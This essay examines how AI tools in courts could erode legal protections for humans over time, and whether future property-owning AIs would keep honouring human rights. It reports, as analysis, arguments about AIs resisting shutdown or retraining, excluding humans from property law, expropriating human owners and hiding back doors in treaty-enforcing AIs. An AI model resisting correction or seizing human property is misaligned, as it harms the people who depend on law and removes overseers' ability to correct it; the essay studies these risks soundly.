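In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a grievance procedure and a policy against discrimination did not by themselves protect an employer from a harassment claim. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* (both 1998), it created a defence for cases in which a supervisor had harassed an employee without firing or demoting her. The employer could win by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure or otherwise protect herself. This gave employers a good reason to set up procedures that worked, but it also meant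 that a procedure could help an employer in court even if employees were afraid to use it.

With AI, an employer could produce a policy, a training record and a 40-page investigation report for every complaint within minutes. A court's summarizing tool would then find everything a careful employer ought to have, even if the employer had not been careful. The humidity software in Ana's building made the same kind of mistake when it gave more weight to a hallway sensor than to a family's complaint.

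But AI could also help courts check whether procedures that exist on paper work in practice. Few judges have time to find out whether any employee has ever won a case under a company's grievance procedure. A model could read ten years of complaints in an afternoon, if the judge asked for this and the employer had to hand over its records.

### AIs that help write the rules for AIs

Legislators can regulate AI systems that distort the law, but Kolt objects that AI systems now write some of the law and much of the code. This complicates what the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in 1999 called "law taming code", the use of law to make the internet and software easier to regulate. Five Anthropic employees and "several Claude models" helped write the constitution that guides Claude, and the models in many cases supplied the first draft. Kolt also cites the creator of Anthropic's programming agent,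 Claude Code, who said in December 2025 that Claude had written all of his contributions to it in the previous 30 days. People gave the models this work without the models scheming to get it. Even so, Kolt calls it "dizzyingly circular" to control AI with rules and institutions that AI helps to build.

Suppose the legislature in Ana's country notices the shrinking notice periods and requires court software to treat tenants fairly. An official has a model draft the regulation that defines "fairly", a contractor has a model write the tests, and the court that reviews the test results uses its own drafting tool. If all these models treat 45 days as normal, the software will pass every test. In the first formula, the checks add little because their errors correlate with the error they are supposed to catch. In the second, the correction rate stays low even though the country now has a law, a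 regulation and a testing programme.

Circularity of this kind isn't new. Legislators live under the laws they write, and corporations have for centuries shaped the rules that govern them. Kolt describes the law's record with corporations and governments as mixed. The circularity does less harm if someone involved compares the results with a source that the models didn't produce. In Ana's country, that source could be judgments from before the court bought its tool, or tenants' own accounts of how long they took to find another home.

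### Whether models are biased against humans

A shared tendency in how AI models interpret legal rules could favour tenants, landlords or neither. The broadest form of the worry depends on a tendency that disadvantages humans in particular, and no study has shown that AI models have one.

The nearest evidence comes from *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), in which models chose between two advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by AI. When GPT-4 had written the AI advertisement, most of the models chose it more than 80% of the time, while human research assistants usually preferred the one by a person. Laurito and colleagues saw this as possible discrimination against humans in general. They considered the same test with summaries of scientific papers inconclusive, because people also tended to like GPT-4's summaries.

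A later version of the study used five models both as writers and as choosers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and confirmed the main result. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. But the reanalysis found no sign that models favoured their own writing over other models' writing, and the data would almost certainly have revealed a preference of five percentage points. The models seem to prefer the same kind of prose, which they could do without recognising or favouring its author.

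Results from other fields are mixed. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written over equivalent ones written by humans. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) had models judge how relevant documents were to a search and found no general bias towards AI-written text. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but tended to rely on the algorithm even when the experts had performed better.

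If a court's model preferred AI prose, it would favour some humans over others, depending on who used AI to write their filings. That could help a landlord with an agent against a tenant who wrote by hand, or a tenant with a chatbot against a landlord without one. The lean towards governments and companies that Patel and colleagues found seems more relevant to human protection today, because legal rights often exist to protect people from them.

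### Competing models, opponents and appeals

If courts bought tools from rival companies, the tools' biases might partly cancel out. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, for example, differed a great deal in their advice on breaking contracts. But the number of suppliers is a poor guide to how independent the tools are. In one of their tests, Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents in financial markets.

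Mixing strong and weak models helps more. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the group's information rose from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. A majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. Courts would have to accept slightly lower accuracy to get mistakes that don't all go the same way.

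Litigation helps because somebody wants to find the mistake. A tenant's lawyer, or the tenant's own AI agent, could search the old judgments and show the judge that 60 days used to be normal. In 1977 the economist Paul Rubin and the law professor George Priest each argued that people go to court more often over inefficient rules than over efficient ones, which gives judges more chances to replace the inefficient ones. If they are right, the correction rate rises as the law drifts further. However, the losers must notice what they have lost, and an appeal must be worth the cost to them, which it wasn't for Ana.

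Large companies also choose which cases to fight. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that parties who are often in court can settle the cases they expect to lose and go to trial with those likely to produce a useful precedent. A landlord with 10,000 flats could do this in disputes over notice periods, while a tenant with one case usually wants only to keep the flat. Cheap AI lawyers could reduce this advantage, particularly if a tenants' union used them to pick its own test cases.

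An appeal can undo years of drift. If the highest court in Ana's country ruled that reasonable notice normally means 60 days, every lower court would have to follow the ruling, and any drafting tool that cited the law correctly would reflect it. But appeal courts need a reason to take a case. The US Supreme Court, for example, often chooses cases because lower courts have disagreed about the same question. Courts that share a model will disagree less often, even when they are all wrong, so their shared errors are less likely to be reviewed.

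## Whether AIs that depend on law would keep its protection of humans

AI agents may join tenants, lawyers and judges in wanting to correct a drifting law. If they one day own property, earn wages and sue in their own names, they will depend on courts and titles much as people do. Some writers expect such AIs to defend the legal order, including the parts that protect humans. AI agents can't own property today, so this expectation and the objections to it rest on theory and on comparisons with human history.

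### Why AIs might protect human property

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asked readers to imagine choosing a country to retire in. They would look for low prices, pleasant company and little risk of theft or violence, and would hardly check how its people answer surveys about values. Hanson thought humans should judge a future full of vastly more capable robots in the same way. He argued that if the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

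Many commenters replied that the robots would simply exterminate humans. Hanson answered the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that everyone else could already gang up on retirees and divide their savings, but this would be hard to organize. Success would also make a similar attack on another group easier, so each attacker might be a later victim. And because retirees live among everyone else, they would hear about the plan early and could fight back or suggest a different victim.

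*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, which is broadly sympathetic to Hanson, concedes that the safety of retirees is weak evidence for the power of law, because compassion could also explain it. A better test is how societies treat people most others would be willing to rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. The post guesses that law still protects them a good deal, but acknowledges that it is easy to steal from them subtly "under the guise of justice".

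Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, has developed the argument furthest. *The case for AI property rights* calls secure property a focal point, an arrangement that parties settle on because each expects the others to. Two people who lose each other in a strange city might both head for the main railway station for the same reason. Assadi gives the example of Alaska, whose private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it all, and they would win a war over it. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards, so people would stop investing and working.

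Assadi's evidence is Russia's economic collapse after the Bolsheviks seized its land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, according to AXRP's February 2026 podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Russia was also coming out of a world war and fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that Alaskans do useful work, but humans might one day do none, and AIs could rob only people who do no useful work. Assadi replied by imagining three generations of AIs, A, B and C, each more capable than the one before. The A models still have jobs, but they can see that they will eventually be as obsolete as humans are, so they would not want a rule that anyone who has stopped being useful loses everything.

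Filan then imagined top models that never become obsolete and do 60% of all work, while weaker models do the rest. Assadi thought the top models would still hesitate to rob humans, because the weaker models might strike or demand higher wages. Filan objected that the top models could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers. Assadi answered that small, cheap models will probably always be best for simple, repetitive work, so the top models would have to replace the ones they destroyed.

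Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Under current law, AI companies own their systems and have a strong incentive to switch off or retrain one whose goals differ from theirs. A capable system with such goals has a strong incentive to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A treaty between humans and AIs would not help, because a serious breach would leave no one able to sue over it.

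They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI could then sell people a cancer cure in return for computing power. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off, so the prospect of many more deals gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. They argue that a right not to be switched off would work less well on its own, because it helps AIs only at humans' expense and humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it.

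This argument depends on future trade with humans being worth more to an AI than the property it could seize. To take invented numbers, if trade is worth 1 a year to an AI that discounts the future at 5%, all future trade is worth 20 today, and the AI would lose by ending it to seize property worth 15. If human work loses value and trade brings only 0.5 a year, future trade is worth 10, and the AI would gain by seizing the property. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep some value for longer than many people think. Even if AIs become better at every job, their time may be so valuable that they leave some jobs to people, just as a surgeon who types quickly still employs a secretary. But AIs could also spend their earnings on becoming more capable, and trade with humans would then stop mattering to them sooner.

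Assadi's version works even if human labour is worth nothing, so it covers people like Ana who may one day live entirely on rent. It also requires many AIs at different levels of ability. Assadi told AXRP that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would still be about 5 to 10% if governments followed the proposal, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

### Why a disputed reading is harder to resist than a seizure

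These arguments are about AIs that consider robbing humans outright. Ana's flat lost 60% of its value even though everyone respected her title to it. AIs that would oppose an open seizure might not notice a loss like hers.

The political scientist Barry Weingast explained in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) why people often fail to defend legal limits they all value. In his basic model, a ruler can stay in power with the support of either of two groups of citizens. If the ruler takes from one group, both must resist to stop the ruler, and a group that resists alone fails and ends up worse off. The groups may also disagree about what the ruler is allowed to do, such as whether a particular tax is legitimate. Limits on power hold only if the ruler expects enough people to resist together, which requires them to agree on what counts as a violation.

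Weingast applied this to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The two main factions, Whigs and Tories, had long disagreed about the limits of royal power, and the king could rely on the Tories against the Whigs. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and leaders of both factions supported his removal. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed what kings must not do, such as suspend laws or raise taxes without Parliament's consent. After that, a king who did any of these things could expect both factions to recognize it as a violation.

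The same reasoning applies to the officials who carry out a government's orders. Dragu and Polborn argue in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (2013) that well-known human rights laws can help administrators predict whether their colleagues will go along with an abuse. For these laws to help, each administrator must also know that the others know them.

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) shows how little ambiguity such a system can tolerate. In its model, a seller sometimes cheats, and only a boycott by both of two buyers can stop it. Each buyer has a private idea of what counts as cheating, so they need a public institution, such as a court, to settle it. A buyer loses out by boycotting, and will do it only if the other buyer seems certain to read the court's rules the same way. Even a buyer who can tolerate some uncertainty about the rules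 may keep dealing with the seller if the other buyer might be confused.

In an invented example, ten groups of AIs own most of a country's economy, and humans own some of its land. When the land ministry acts against human owners, each group can resist by refusing to deal with the ministry. Each group that resists loses 2. If at least six groups resist, the ministry backs down and each resister gains 5, because its own property is safer. If *p* is the chance that at least five others join, resisting brings 5*p* − 2 on average, so a group benefits on average only if *p* is above 40%.

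A group that resists needs at least five of the other nine to join. If it thinks each of them decides independently, its estimate of a single group's behaviour determines the result:

| Chance that any one other group resists | Chance that at least five of nine do | Average result of resisting |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | +2.9 |
| 60% | 73% | +1.7 |
| 40% | 27% | −0.7 |
| 20% | 2% | −1.9 |

Suppose the ministry cancels every human title. All ten groups see this at once and know that the others see it too. Each might think any other group is 80% likely to resist, so they all resist and the ministry backs down.

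Suppose a statute has always required owners to keep land "in proper order", and the ministry starts reading this as a duty to file hourly reports in a format that only software can produce. Owners who don't file lose their rent. Some groups consider this a sensible update, others consider it an attack on property, and no group is sure what the others think. If each group puts the chance of any other group resisting at 40%, none resists. This could happen even if all ten groups privately thought the ministry was wrong.

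Small changes have another advantage over a seizure because each may be too minor to be worth resisting. Stopping one new filing duty might be worth only 1 to each group. Since a group loses 2 by resisting, none would resist even if success were certain. Twenty such changes could still lower each group's security by 20.

But AIs may be better at this than people. Software could read every ruling the ministry makes and file objections for almost nothing. If a group lost 0.5 by resisting instead of 2, it would resist a change worth 5 whenever it thought the chance of success was above 10%, and a change worth 1 whenever it thought the chance was above 50%. If all ten groups ran on the same model, each could also guess what the others thought from its own opinion. The shared model would solve Weingast's problem, but it could just as easily lead all ten groups to accept the ministry's reading.

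AIs that depend on law would also have more reason to resist changes that hurt them as well as humans. Like Ana, an AI landlord would pay for the ministry's sensors and lose rent because of its slow checks on tenants. But it could file its own documents and would not need insurance against an agent's mistakes. Hanson hoped that robots would use the same law among themselves as with humans. In this example they do, but the same law still costs a human owner more.

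Some losses would not look like violations to anyone. *On Owning Galaxies*, a post sceptical that property rights would survive very advanced AI, suggests that an AI could get people to sign away their property in legally binding contracts. Other AIs that own property would have no reason to worry, since the contracts would be valid and they would expect to read their own more carefully.

Assadi doesn't rule out partial losses. The AXRP interview discusses Thomas Jefferson's policy of encouraging Native Americans to take up modern farming, which might require only a tenth of their land, and pressing them to sell the rest. Jefferson wrote in 1803 that he would be glad to see influential Native people run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay it off. Assadi considers this policy economically rational, though not necessarily just. AIs could follow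 the same policy with humans, respecting every owner's property title until the owner fell deep into debt and agreed to sell.

### Firm law among AIs, and none for humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AIs could leave humans out of their agreements about property. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine two AIs that agree not to touch each other's things without a deal. Neither has any reason to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans. If one of them later takes human property, the other need not conclude that it will be robbed too, just as a person who watches a farmer collect eggs doesn't worry about being robbed by the farmer.

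Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AIs would need precedents to trust each other. AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can verify their honesty, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all. Humans could not take part, because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a legal order in which humans own nearly everything to a city whose laws give most property and all big decisions to mice. It is fairly safe to predict that the humans in that city would take over, though nobody can predict when or how.

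Slave societies show that people can keep property secure for themselves while completely excluding a class of people from that protection. For generations, courts in the American South enforced contracts, mortgages and wills among free people while treating enslaved people as property that their owners could borrow against. White owners did not conclude that this put their own titles in danger. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court even used the constitutional protection of property to defend slavery. Chief Justice Roger Taney reasoned that a congressional ban on slavery in a territory would deprive slaveholders of their property without due process of law.

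People close to the dividing line were much less safe. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a Black person accused of being a runaway could not testify, and the official who decided the case earned $10 for sending the person into slavery but only $5 for letting them go. In 1859 Arkansas ordered free Black people to leave the state or face enslavement. An AI would have good reason to object to the exclusion of humans if it feared newer models might class it with them, but not if it expected to remain protected.

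Hadfield and Weingast's model also gives the pessimists some support. In the model, law has to suit both buyers because a boycott fails unless both join. They add in a footnote that the law needs to protect only those who are essential to enforcing it. Today that includes a great many people, since police officers can refuse orders and customers can stay away. If AIs did the policing, judging and trading, humans might no longer be essential.

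### Replies to the exclusion argument

Assadi thinks comparing humans to hens is misleading, because hens can't understand an offer, let alone a contract, and have never owned anything under the farmer's law. Assadi prefers to compare AIs and humans to Amazon and someone who sells ice cream on a beach. The seller couldn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, but understands enough law to own a cart, and Amazon doesn't take it. Humans and AIs would likewise start out in the same system of property.

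Filan countered that animals do understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. If fear of setting a bad precedent protected weaker groups, humans who expect more capable AIs would already be sparing pigs. Assadi replied that animals don't respect the lives of others, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might one day treat them, whereas every AI will know that more capable ones are coming. Filan noted that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians, although they have thought about more capable AIs more than almost anyone else has. Their behaviour suggests that knowing about future AIs is not enough to make someone protect a weaker group for the sake of the precedent.

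The reply about obsolete AIs depends on whom they expect their successors to rob. Every model that expects to become useless is in danger if AIs rob humans for being useless, but perhaps not if they rob humans for being human. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* acknowledges that when one boundary is far more obvious than any other, robbing the people behind it can look like a special case that nobody need expect to happen again. The post therefore recommends never giving humans and AIs separate laws, and welcomes a wide variety of AIs and human-machine mixtures that would blur the boundary.

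Bending the law for one class could also make it less reliable for everyone else. *The logic of commitment*, a book chapter on the rule of law, argues that people can commit to a legal system under many kinds of institutions, provided its law is equal. Wallis and North, writing about how countries developed impersonal rules, warn that such rules last only if governments prevent new exemptions for elites. In a modern economy, exceptions against humans would also affect AIs with financial ties to them. If a court cancelled Ana's title, an AI bank that had lent her money against it would lose its collateral. A company with human and AI shareholders would not know which of its assets were safe.

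The law of slavery settled some messy cases quite easily. In 1662 Virginia gave each child its mother's status, free or enslaved, which settled the position of children with one free parent. AIs could similarly pay off the bank and cancel the title anyway. Mixed ownership makes exclusion more expensive, but probably not impossible.

The last reply is that coalitions rarely form along the most obvious line. In the First World War, Britain allied with Japan against Germany, even though the British and German peoples had much in common. Assadi sees no special reason why future conflicts should set all AIs against all humans rather than one mixed alliance against another. On this view, refusing AIs any rights would be the surest way to unite them. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in the massacre of free people regardless of what each person had done, as in Haiti in 1804.

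Assadi also notes that conquerors have usually left the conquered some of their property. The Mongols reportedly planned to turn northern China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax its farmers instead. Assadi's clearest exception is Tasmania, where British colonists took the whole island and killed most of its Aboriginal people, though descendants of the survivors still live there. Assadi attributes this to a huge technology gap and the lack of any shared property system, and expects neither if AIs develop gradually within human institutions.

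The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. They had taken up modern farming, signed treaties with the United States and adopted a written constitution. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia gave the land to white citizens by lottery anyway, and in 1838 federal troops drove most of the Cherokee out. Assadi blames Andrew Jackson's racism and argues that the removal was irrational because it made other tribes distrust the government and made later wars more costly. That may be right, but white Georgians still trusted their own land titles, and the Cherokee were driven out even though they shared part of a legal system with the United States.

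### When each side is right

The argument that AIs would keep law's protection of humans is strongest if there are many AIs, none can defeat the rest, and most expect newer models to overtake them. It also requires that AIs developed within human courts and markets, and that they share so many loans, companies and contracts with people that the two groups are hard to separate. Openly seizing human property would then threaten a large part of the AI economy, so AIs would have selfish reasons to prevent it.

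Even then, the peace might not last. Filan suggested on AXRP that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying some expropriation, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63%. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but thought the other AIs might stop the offender to protect the system.

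Yudkowsky and Soares are right if one AI quickly outgrows everyone else, because it would then need neither trade nor allies. Assadi accepts this, and in January 2026 put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares are also right if many AIs can trust each other without relying on precedent. Assadi doubts that AIs can trust each other completely in this way. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and if two parties built an AI together to enforce a treaty, one of them might hide a back door in it. But AIs would not need complete trust to exclude humans from the law's protection, just as slaveholders did not need it to exclude the people they enslaved.

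Neither set of conditions covers the gradual erosion of protection through interpretation. AIs that resist every seizure might still accept many small reinterpretations that each weaken humans' protection slightly. The hopeful argument would cover these only if AIs recognized a violation even when the text stayed the same, and expected other AIs to recognize it too. Clear, published limits would help, as the Declaration of Rights helped the Whigs and Tories, but words like "reasonable" and "proper" would still leave plenty of room for dispute.

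Much of this would matter less if AIs valued human welfare for its own sake. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, compares what people gain from trading with the world economy to what they would gain if the world economy wanted above all to please them. Assadi agrees that property rights for AIs would have little point if developers could guarantee such values forever. Assadi expects the first advanced AIs to be fairly easy to align, but thinks the values of later generations may drift, and wants the law in place for when that happens.

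*On Owning Galaxies* doubts that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would keep whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over. Such an AI might give Ana's flat to a family that needed it more and make sure that she lived well somewhere else. She would still be secure, but she might object to losing her property. A commenter on the post replied that AIs might instead follow their developers' written instructions, including instructions to obey national law, in which case money and ownership could carry on much as before.

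Concern for humans would also change the example of the ten groups. When each group lost only 1 from a disputed reading, none would give up 2 to resist it. If each group also placed a value of 3 on the security of the humans it affected, stopping the reading would be worth 4 to each group, and a group would resist whenever it thought the chance of enough others joining was above 50%.

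## How the change could be detected and limited

AIs and people can resist a new reading of the law only if they notice it, so the correction rate *k* depends partly on measurement. Ana's court could measure drift by replaying old cases, having human judges decide a sample of current ones, or tracking what people recover. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

### Replaying old cases

The court would start with several hundred notice disputes that human judges decided before the court bought its drafting tool. Staff would remove the names and outcomes, keep the facts as the judges found them, and have the tool set a notice period in each case. They would compare its answers with the judges' and repeat the test whenever the tool changed.

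Detecting a small lean takes many cases. If the tool and the judge typically differ by 20 days in a single case, the average difference over *n* cases is uncertain by about 20 / √*n* days. With 100 cases the uncertainty is 2 days, so a lean of 3 days could easily be chance. With 400 cases it falls to 1 day, and a 3-day lean would be unlikely to arise by chance.

The result also depends on which archive the tool can search. With only the old judgments, it would set an average of 57 days every year, 3 below the human average of 60 because of its own lean. With the archive it uses in practice, which is full of its own judgments, the average would fall to 45 days by the fifth year. Staff who tested the tool with only the old judgments would conclude that nothing was getting worse.

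Staff should look at the spread of the answers as well as the average. A tool that gave everyone 60 days would match the old average, but the family with exams in June would lose the 90 days a judge might have given them. Staff should also include unpublished cases, because a model may reproduce the outcomes of published ones from its training data.

Once staff have prepared the cases, replaying them takes little work. But because the facts in these cases are already settled, the test would miss a tool that leaves a sick child out of its summary of the file.

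### When the statute itself has changed

A replay is fair only if the tool is given the law that applied when the judge decided the case. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 79,394 (50.7%) cite law that has since changed. The share ranged from 23% at an appeal court for specialised cases, whose decisions go back only to 2016, to 67% at the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935. The paper calls these changes drift, but they are amendments and repeals, which change the law's form.

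In one of these cases, from 2014, a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age payment. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model applying today's text awards her the money. An auditor who overlooked the amendment might think the model had become too generous.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured this effect on 13 models, scoring their answers out of 10. The models scored 0.25 points lower on average when using the current text of an amended section than when using the old text, and 0.79 points lower when the section they needed had been repealed. Amendments that only changed the wording didn't lower their scores. Checking whether a model cited the right section doesn't reveal the problem, because an amended section usually keeps its number.

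An auditor could use only cases whose cited law has not changed, which would leave about 77,000 of the Thai decisions. That would favour recent cases and stable areas of law. The auditor could instead supply the old text, which requires an archive of every version. The Thai archive holds almost 395,000 dated texts of about 106,000 sections. A high court can also openly adopt a new reading of a section without any change in its text. The auditor would have to record those rulings too, or ordinary legal development would look like drift.

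### Asking human judges to decide the same cases

Human panels could catch factual errors. Each month the court would pick some of its current cases at random and send the complete files, without the AI's summary or draft, to three judges elsewhere. They would decide each case without knowing what the court had decided. A second panel would decide some of the same cases, to show how much human judges disagree with each other.

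Unlike the experts in Volokh's proposed test, who read finished opinions, the panel has to reach its own result from the file. This takes much more time. If three judges each spent four hours on each of 200 cases a year, they would need 2,400 hours in total, or about a year and a half of one judge's working time.

The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) illustrates the practical difficulties. Between December 2025 and March 2026, 22 volunteer judges tried nine AI agents for tasks such as translation and looking up legislation. The court had planned a control group but dropped it because the weekly meetings and individual support took so much effort that it could not run the group with the same rigour.

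Panel members may also have come to think that 45 days is normal. Retired judges would remember the older practice, but they might cling to a reading that a higher court had properly replaced. All of them would see only disputes that reached a court, so they would miss Ana's claim over the kitchen floor, which went to a private service under her lease.

### Tracking what people recover

The most direct way to test whether the law still protects people is to follow those with comparable problems and record what they end up with. Each year, researchers might take tenants whose landlords kept a deposit of 1,000, including tenants who settled or never complained, and record how much each got back, how long it took and what it cost them.

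Court statistics are a poor substitute because most disputes settle, and people settle according to what they think a court would do. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties tend to settle the clear cases and fight over the close ones. When the law shifts, different cases become close, and the share that plaintiffs win in court may hardly change. In this example, 80 of 100 tenants settle and 20 go to court:

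| | Before the drift | After the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Average settlement | 800 | 500 |
| Tenants' win rate in court | 50% | 50% |
| Average recovery in court | 500 | 500 |
| Average recovery of all 100 tenants | 740 | 500 |

The tenants now recover about a third less than they used to, but the court's records show no change. Panels that review only court cases would also miss this loss.

Recoveries can also fall for other reasons. Landlords may have less money in a recession. If AI helps more tenants complain, some of the new claims will be weak, so the average recovery per claim could fall even as more tenants get something back. Counting everyone who lost a deposit, whether or not they complained, avoids mistaking that drop for a loss to tenants. Giving the tool to some courts earlier than others, preferably at random, would also help by allowing a comparison between them. The Quebec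 pilot staggered its judges' access in a similar way.

Such a study would take years and need access to private settlements. It would also have to follow landlords, since they may gain what tenants lose. Even then it would miss non-financial losses, such as no longer getting reasons from a human judge.

### Why audits expire

By the time an audit is finished, the court may be using a different model. Facchini (2026) studied this problem in *Auditing a Moving Target*, using models that acted as investors. The models read a startup's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much, while Facchini varied only the founder's name and university. Facchini made 248,400 requests over 13 months.

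Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and a hosting company had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini had used. OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under the same name, but identical prompts now produced a different pattern of bias, for unknown reasons. Its preference for founders from elite universities, for example, had fallen to about four fifths of its earlier size. No single change passed the strictest statistical test, but the nine effects Facchini measured had together changed more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.005).

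Every model Facchini tested preferred elite universities, though the preference sometimes took a different form in newer models than in older ones. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, when it invested, gave them about €30,000 more. With its successor, the gap in funding rates was 33 points and the gap in amounts was only about €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. Similarly, a court that monitored only the length of notice periods could miss that a tool had begun to reject more tenants' claims.

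Buyers get little warning of such changes. Providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and no contract that Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice, although their own policies stated six. In October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in a changelog, but the model's responses did not mention it.

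Facchini recommends recording which version produced each response and repeating the audit whenever the provider changes the model. A court could also run a downloadable model on its own computers, so that only the court could change it. The court would need the staff and equipment, and would have to forgo improvements or pay for a new audit with each upgrade. Even an unchanged model can drift if, like the tool in Ana's town, it relies on its own recent judgments.

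### Keeping judgment with judges

Courts can avoid some of this work by keeping AI out of their decisions. Quebec's chief justices signed guidelines to this effect on 31 August 2026, covering every level from the municipal courts to the Court of Appeal. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* advises judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence, deciding the outcome or drafting any part of their reasons. They may use it for minor tasks, such as building a chronology from facts they have already identified, if they check everything.

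The guidelines followed a report in March that a Quebec decision had cited nonexistent cases. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) says this added to the courts' sense of urgency. But the guidelines are only recommendations, according to the courts' announcement, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026).

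*Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026) reports that Quebec's Superior Court set aside a labour arbitrator's decision because AI had helped to write the reasons. The court was concerned, among other things, that AI's rigid logic does not suit decisions that call for discretion. A litigant who can prove that AI wrote the reasons may therefore have a remedy.

The guidelines let judges use AI to summarize what a document says but not to select what is relevant. This distinction will be difficult to maintain because any summary leaves things out, which involves some selection. The guidelines also address only judges, although clerks often write the first draft. British Columbia's Court of Appeal has policies for both judges and clerks, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*.

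Mondaq reports that Canada's Federal Court promised in September 2025 not to use generative AI to decide cases or write judgments without first consulting the public. American federal courts circulated interim guidance in July 2025 that cautions against delegating decisions to AI, but efforts to adopt formal rules have stalled. New York legislators have proposed a bill on AI in court opinions. A statute would carry more weight than a recommendation, but litigants would still have trouble proving that a judge had broken it.

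Some reformers would rather have the judiciary run its own testing environment to try out tools before judges rely on them. Quebec's pilot came close to this. Evaluators asked each agent ten questions. For agents that answered questions about legislation, they checked whether the answer quoted the right article and was relevant and complete. These checks are useful, but a tool could pass them all and still treat 45 days as reasonable notice. A testing environment would need replayed cases to catch that.

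Keeping AI out of judgments can also slow courts down. The Quebec guidelines acknowledge that checking AI's work can cancel out the time it saves, and a court that doesn't use AI drafts may keep litigants waiting for months. The restrictions would also miss drift that starts outside the courtroom, in leases, private dispute services or a ministry's software.

### Building AI that follows the law

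Other limits apply to the AI systems themselves, including those that landlords and ministries use. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", agents that refuse to break the law even when their owners tell them to. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a later paper led by Kolt and Caputo to which O'Keefe contributed, makes this part of a broader programme. Besides obeying legal rules, AI systems would use lawyers' methods to interpret unclear instructions, and developers would borrow legal structures such as a trustee's duty of loyalty.

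Ana's agent would then refuse to keep a tenant's deposit unlawfully, even if she asked. A duty of loyalty would stop it from taking commissions on her boiler, and might require it to ask her before giving up her right to go to court. Elected legislatures would have made many of the rules it followed, whereas AI companies now write most of the principles that guide their models.

Developers could make AI follow the law through training, standing instructions or filters that block illegal actions. Training can cost much more than instructions, and outsiders can rarely inspect either, so the paper suggests disclosure rules and independent tests. It calls legal compliance a "lower bound" for safe behaviour, because the law permits many harmful things. The 14-day limit in Ana's lease was lawful in her country, so a law-following agent would have enforced it. Law-following AI would therefore miss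 drift that happens through valid contracts.

### Making interpretation more consistent

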